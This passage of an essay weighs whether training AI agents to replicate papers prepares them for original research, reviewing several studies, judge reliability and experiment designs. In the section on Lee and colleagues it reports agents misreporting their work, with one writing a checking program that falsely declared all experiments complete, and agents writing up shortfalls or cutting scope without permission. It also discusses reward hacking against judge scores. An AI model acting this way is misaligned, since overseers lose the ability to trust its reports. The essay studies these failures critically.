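6. Grade the attempts again without their write-ups, then with judges from at least two other companies. Have a person examine the criteria on which the grades change.
7. Ask experts to rank a random sample of attempts without seeing the rubric or the scores. Include cases in which the judge preferred each of the agents. At the £150 per ranking that Inherent paid, 50 rankings would cost £7,500.
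8. Give the judge some attempts whose proper grade is already known, such as one with invented data, one without the key component, and an honest experiment on a claim known to be false. If it gives high marks to either of the first two or low marks to the third, change the judge or the rubric before relying on any of its scores.

When the scores are used as training rewards, developers should save attempts from every stage of training and repeat steps 6 and 7 on them. If the judge's scores keep rising after the experts' and other judges' scores have levelled off, developers should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the agent.

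## Testing whether replication prepares an agent for new research

An agent that can replicate papers would be much more useful if the skill carried over to research whose results nobody knows yet. Falck and colleagues suggest it may. They call replication the first step in a curriculum that leaves the agent more to work out at each step, with original research further along. Their argument has four premises, and testing each would require different evidence.

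### Why replication might teach research

Authors leave out details that a replicator has to supply. Even the well-documented papers in PaperBench needed clarifications from their authors. It is less clear how much these gaps matter. Researchers could test this by running one agent on the same papers with and without the clarifications. If the scores barely differed, replication would mostly consist of following instructions, and an agent would learn little about research from it.

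The next premise is that filling a gap in a paper takes hypotheses and experiments. An agent might guess at a missing setting, see the training fail, work out why and try something else. But it might also use the most common option, as some agents did with the physics papers in PRBench. Someone could check which happens more often by counting, in the logs, the gaps for which an agent tried at least two options and chose between them by their results. Papers that used an unusual option would be best for this, because the common one gives the wrong answer.

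Falck and colleagues offer some evidence on this point. For nine randomly chosen held-out tasks, they took the best of Faraday's eight attempts and had the judge score the figures Faraday produced along the way. Whenever the score passed its previous best, Claude Opus 5 labelled the insight behind the improvement. They conclude that Faraday builds on its own discoveries and has learned to value insights for their own sake. However, a best score so far can never go down, and the best of eight attempts is likely to be one in which something improved. The same plot for the untrained Qwen model would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

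The argument depends most on its third premise, that new research needs the same skill. Someone planning an original experiment also has to choose the data, the comparisons and a feasible scale. But original research may need other skills too, and a lack of those may hold an agent back. To settle this, somebody has to train a model on replication and then test it on new research. Comparing agents' replication scores with the quality of their original work would not be enough, because a stronger model will probably do better at both.

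Finally, many human researchers begin by replicating known results, but they also have supervisors, colleagues and other kinds of practice, so their success doesn't show that replication made them good researchers. Randomly assigning students to replicate papers or do something else would test this better. Even a clear result would apply to AI only by analogy, though, because students learn from a few replications and a lot of discussion, whereas Faraday's model learned from scores on about 53,000 attempts.

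### What a published paper supplies

Replication also differs from original research in ways that could stop the skill from carrying over.

An agent replicating a famous paper can assume that the result is attainable. If its first attempt fails, it has probably made a mistake, so it should keep adjusting the experiment until the effect appears. In original research the idea may simply be wrong, and the same habit could lead the agent to report noise as a finding. One test would be to give models with and without replication training an unlabeled mixture of true and false claims, and count how often each model reports confirming a false one. A higher count for the trained model would suggest that it had learned this habit from replication.

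In a Replica task, the paper also supplies the question, the comparisons to make, the results to plot and the measure of success. Researchers could remove this guidance in stages, giving the agent the full paper, then only the question and an outline of the method, then only the question. If Faraday's lead over the untrained model shrank at each stage, that would suggest that its skill depended on the parts removed.

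Faraday's training set contains no failed projects, because Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers. Faraday therefore had little chance to learn when to drop an idea that looked promising. Many research groups probably have records of abandoned projects, and some of these could become tasks that reward an agent for recognising the failure. Training one model with such tasks and another without them would show whether they make a difference.

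The judge also sees the original figure, which shows the answer. No such figure exists for an open question, so even if Faraday's skill carried over, developers could not use the same reward to train it further on new research. They could test how much the judge relies on the figure by having it regrade old attempts without it. If the ranking barely changed, the reward might also work for experiments with unknown results.

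### Faraday on altered and larger tasks

Faraday's results on the held-out science papers are evidence that its replication skill carries over to new subjects. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday learned a general way to approach underspecified replications. They may be right, but the held-out tasks were still replications, with the same instructions, time limit and kind of rubric as in training.

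The 20 altered tasks, two made from each of ten Replica figures, go a little further. For example, a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov showed that a neural network can reduce each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers and keep the different digits apart, while the standard linear method mixes the digits together. One variant uses images of letters instead, and the other keeps the digits but changes the paper's claim to say that the network does no better than the linear method.

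Faraday and Codex each made eight attempts at every variant, and GPT-5.5 judged them. Faraday had the higher average score on 19 of the 20 variants. If the two agents were equally good and the variants independent, Faraday would lead on 19 or more only about once in 50,000 such comparisons. Variants of the same figure are not fully independent, but Faraday's lead in the judge's scores is still unlikely to be due to chance. Falck and colleagues say that, "in a weak sense", Faraday innovates better than a frontier model, but caution that nobody has checked the judge against people on tasks like these.

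Even the weak claim seems too strong. Changing digits to letters leaves the agent with a complete paper to follow, so it mainly tests whether the agent can adapt a method to another dataset. The reversed claims are worse because an agent could match the rewritten figure about digits by training the neural network badly, so a high score might reflect poor science.

The altered tasks also lack a comparison with the untrained Qwen model, so we can't tell what the training contributed. It would help to know whether Faraday's lead over Codex was smaller on the variants than on the ten original figures. A smaller lead would suggest that Faraday partly depends on recalling published results, and a steady one that it doesn't.

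The eight full-size tasks test whether habits learned in an hour carry over when the agent has far more time and computing power. Five of the figures come from science papers and three from machine-learning papers. Three of the eight papers appeared after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have relied on memory for those. Faraday's five wins over Claude Opus 4.8 were too few to rule out chance. More time and hardware also make replication more demanding, but they don't make the question more open.

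The authors who commented on Faraday's work had written four papers, on predicting the energies of molecules, designing molecules with a neural network, training one agent for many kinds of task, and automating research. They liked parts of the replications, including how closely the code followed one paper's equation, but complained about a badly written paragraph on the design of a dataset and needlessly convoluted code. Their mixed views of the simplified experiments are the most relevant here, because designing a small test of an idea is a large part of original research. The team reports the authors' remarks rather than scores. At least one of the authors, Chris Lu, had also commented on a draft of Inherent's paper.

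### Training a model to plan research

None of Faraday's tests on altered or larger tasks compared a trained model with its untrained original. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, but their human experts judged research plans, not finished research.

A language model extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers accepted at leading conferences. It wrote the goal as the authors might have seen it before they had a solution, and based the rubric on what they went on to do. A second model kept the ten best criteria for each paper. One goal was to find an automatic way of improving the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Its rubric included requirements stated in the goal, such as working without human help, and unstated ones, such as deciding when to stop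 making changes.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. It wrote a plan of up to 750 words for each goal, and a frozen copy of the same model graded the plan. The copy had access to the rubric and also checked each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not overlooking flaws. The reward was the share of criteria that passed, minus a penalty for breaking the format or the word limit. Like Falck and colleagues, they used GRPO with groups of eight.

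Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans by the trained and untrained models for 100 goals from papers outside the training set. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won on each question:

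| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements of the goal? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes if carried out exactly? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues think this happened because the grader was poor at judging cost and effort. Scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also rose until about step 120. After that, only the training grader's scores kept rising. The team used the version from step 100, but a longer run would have rewarded unnecessary detail.

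The three experts also often disagreed about individual goals. They were unanimous on only 33 of the 100, preferring the trained model on 31 and the untrained one on two. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model 70% of the time, we would expect them to agree on the trained model for about 34 goals and the untrained one for about 3, so the unanimous cases add little evidence beyond the overall 70% figure. A panel of three language models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 with the experts' consensus, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

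This study provides better evidence than the altered Replica tasks that a model can learn something general from published papers. A version trained only on medical papers also improved by 15% over the untrained model on machine-learning goals, though language models graded that comparison. But Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mainly draw out planning ability the model already had. The goals also come from projects that succeeded, and nobody carried out the plans. An expert's guess about which plan would work takes much less work than an experiment, but we don't know how often such guesses are right.

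### Six days on an unpublished question

Other researchers have tested agents on whole research projects without training them for it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave the agent each question and some background, but not the paper or its findings. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

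One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because the data have changed. The detector has to work without the correct answers and must not raise the alarm over harmless changes.

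For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credit and open access to the internet. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program that let it start helper agents. It had instructions to seek reviews from other AI systems while it worked. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to add the sixth day, and to ask for a more readable draft. Otherwise the agents worked without human help, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments.

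The authors gave the paper on personality 2 out of 6, a reject, and the paper on the detector 1 out of 6, a strong reject. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas. The problems began when those hypotheses failed. On the detector question, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion a "huge leap".

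An AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection before the agent finished. Across about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving too little for the write-up. It found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas Claude had mostly relied on artificial ones, but it also failed to make a new contribution.

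Replication could plausibly train away some of these faults. The agents tested ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, and Faraday's best attempts on Replica stood out for more thorough experiments. Replica's rubrics also give marks for good use of time, though managing an hour is much easier than managing six days. The agents also forgot instructions during the run, and hour-long tasks give little practice at remembering them for days.

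Other faults have no counterpart in replication. The agents didn't recognise that a result was too weak to publish, and they didn't abandon an approach and start again. In a Replica task, the paper has already settled which approach works and which result matters. The agents did come up with sensible hypotheses when the specification was vague, which is the skill Falck and colleagues emphasise, but they still failed. This counts against the premise that replication and new research depend on the same skill, or at least suggests that the skill they share is not what holds current agents back.

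The results call for caution because the study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions to compare them with. Some reviewers are also co-authors of the study. Core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they warn that this could have influenced the design. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up weak negative results. Even so, given scores of 1 and 2, a different reviewer would be unlikely to reach the opposite verdict.

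As far as anyone has published, neither model had replication training like Faraday's, so the study can't show whether such training would have helped. It does show that the models have plenty of room for improvement, and which mistakes a better-trained agent would have to avoid.

### Open problems with a scientist's criteria

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested more agents on more questions by writing the criteria for success in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another was to develop a method that reconstructs functions faster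 than existing ones.

The agent starts with the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and, unlike in Replica, all the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. It can use the internet and has no time limit. When it stops, the software restarts it up to five times to check and improve its work. It must submit a paper, the code and the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

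One rubric covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The other covers the research direction, including the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a criterion passed only if at least three gradings agreed. A submission was valid only if it passed every criterion in both rubrics. None of the 135 submissions did. These are the results for the nine agents, each with 15 submissions:

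| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Direction criteria passed | Submissions passing every integrity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
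| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the strict rule. A missing required file makes a submission invalid, just as a false finding does, and 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. With a threshold of 90% instead of 100%, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of the 15 problems. But 83 submissions missed a scientific target. GPT-6 Astra both judged the submissions and scored highest, so its lead calls for the same caution as GPT-5.5's scores on Replica.

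The integrity results differ sharply from those of Kirgis and colleagues, who read the logs and code of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found no significant reward hacking. They looked for experiments or data that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusions more compelling. Lee and colleagues also count mismatches between the paper and the code, which were the most common fault and can come from carelessness. The instructions also differed, since the agents in the shadow evaluations were told to check their helpers' work. They caught five false or misreported results before these reached the final draft.

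Lee and colleagues also read a random sample of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent was too easily satisfied when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a checking program based on that schedule, which reported that all 41 experiments were complete. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. An agent's longer attempts scored no better than its shorter ones.

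These problems fall between replication and fully open research. The scientist supplies the question and the standard of success, but the judge has no known answer to compare with, and nobody knows whether one exists. Agents fail even when given the question, so choosing it can't be their only difficulty. Replication training might help, because many of the failures were in running the planned experiments and reporting them accurately, and agents practise both in replication. But the training may need to put more weight on accurate reporting. On Replica's training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 for integrity, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed the integrity rubric on none of the 15 open problems.

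### An experiment that would settle the matter

Goel and colleagues compared a trained model with its untrained original but didn't have either carry out the research. The two studies of open questions had agents carry out the research without varying their training. A decisive experiment would have trained and untrained versions of the same agent carry out the research.

A test of whether replication prepares an agent for new research would start with three copies of the same base model. The first would receive no further training. The second would train on replications, as Faraday did. The third would train on other long tasks, such as programming problems whose solutions a program can check, using the same amount of computing as the second. All three would have the same tools, including Codex, and the same time and budget when tested.

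The third copy matters because the untrained Qwen model used Codex badly, and almost any long training with Codex might have taught it to delegate and to keep working until time ran out. If the model trained on replications beat the untrained one but only matched the third copy, its improvement would come from general habits like these. If it beat both, the improvement would probably come from replication itself.

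The test questions should come from unpublished papers whose authors are willing to help, as in the shadow evaluations. Those authors, or other experts in the same field, would rank the three results without knowing which model produced each. Rankings are better than decisions to accept or reject, because experts might reject everything, and the decisions wouldn't distinguish the models. The agents should also be free to report that they found nothing, and some questions should come from projects that the authors abandoned.

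How many questions would it take? Suppose experts prefer the replication-trained model to one of the others with probability p on each question. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions has to be about

n ≈ (0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True rate of preference | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 195 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

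Detecting a 70% preference, the size Goel and colleagues found for plans, would therefore take about 47 questions. If three models each attempted every question, at $3,000 of model use per attempt as in the shadow evaluations, the attempts would cost about $420,000, not including GPUs, experts or training the third model. It would probably be harder to find 47 groups of authors willing to share unpublished work than to raise the money.

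Faraday could not take on six-day projects as it stands, because its program never shortens the record of its work. Falck and colleagues estimate that this record would fill even the model's maximum context in about eight hours. The questions would have to be small enough to answer in that time, or the developers would have to add a way to summarise earlier work and give it to all three models.

A smaller version would be worth running first. Inherent already has both Faraday and the untrained model, and Lee and colleagues have published their 15 problems. With so few problems, counting how often one model beats the other would detect only a very large difference, but comparing the share of criteria passed could detect a smaller one. The judge would also be a different model from the one used to train Faraday. A disappointing result would be evidence against training on Replica's 242 tasks,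 but it wouldn't show that a much larger and more varied set would fail too.

None of these four teams reports having run the full experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with newer models and better agent programs, which would show whether agents are improving but not whether replication training is the reason. AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so one may have made a similar comparison privately.
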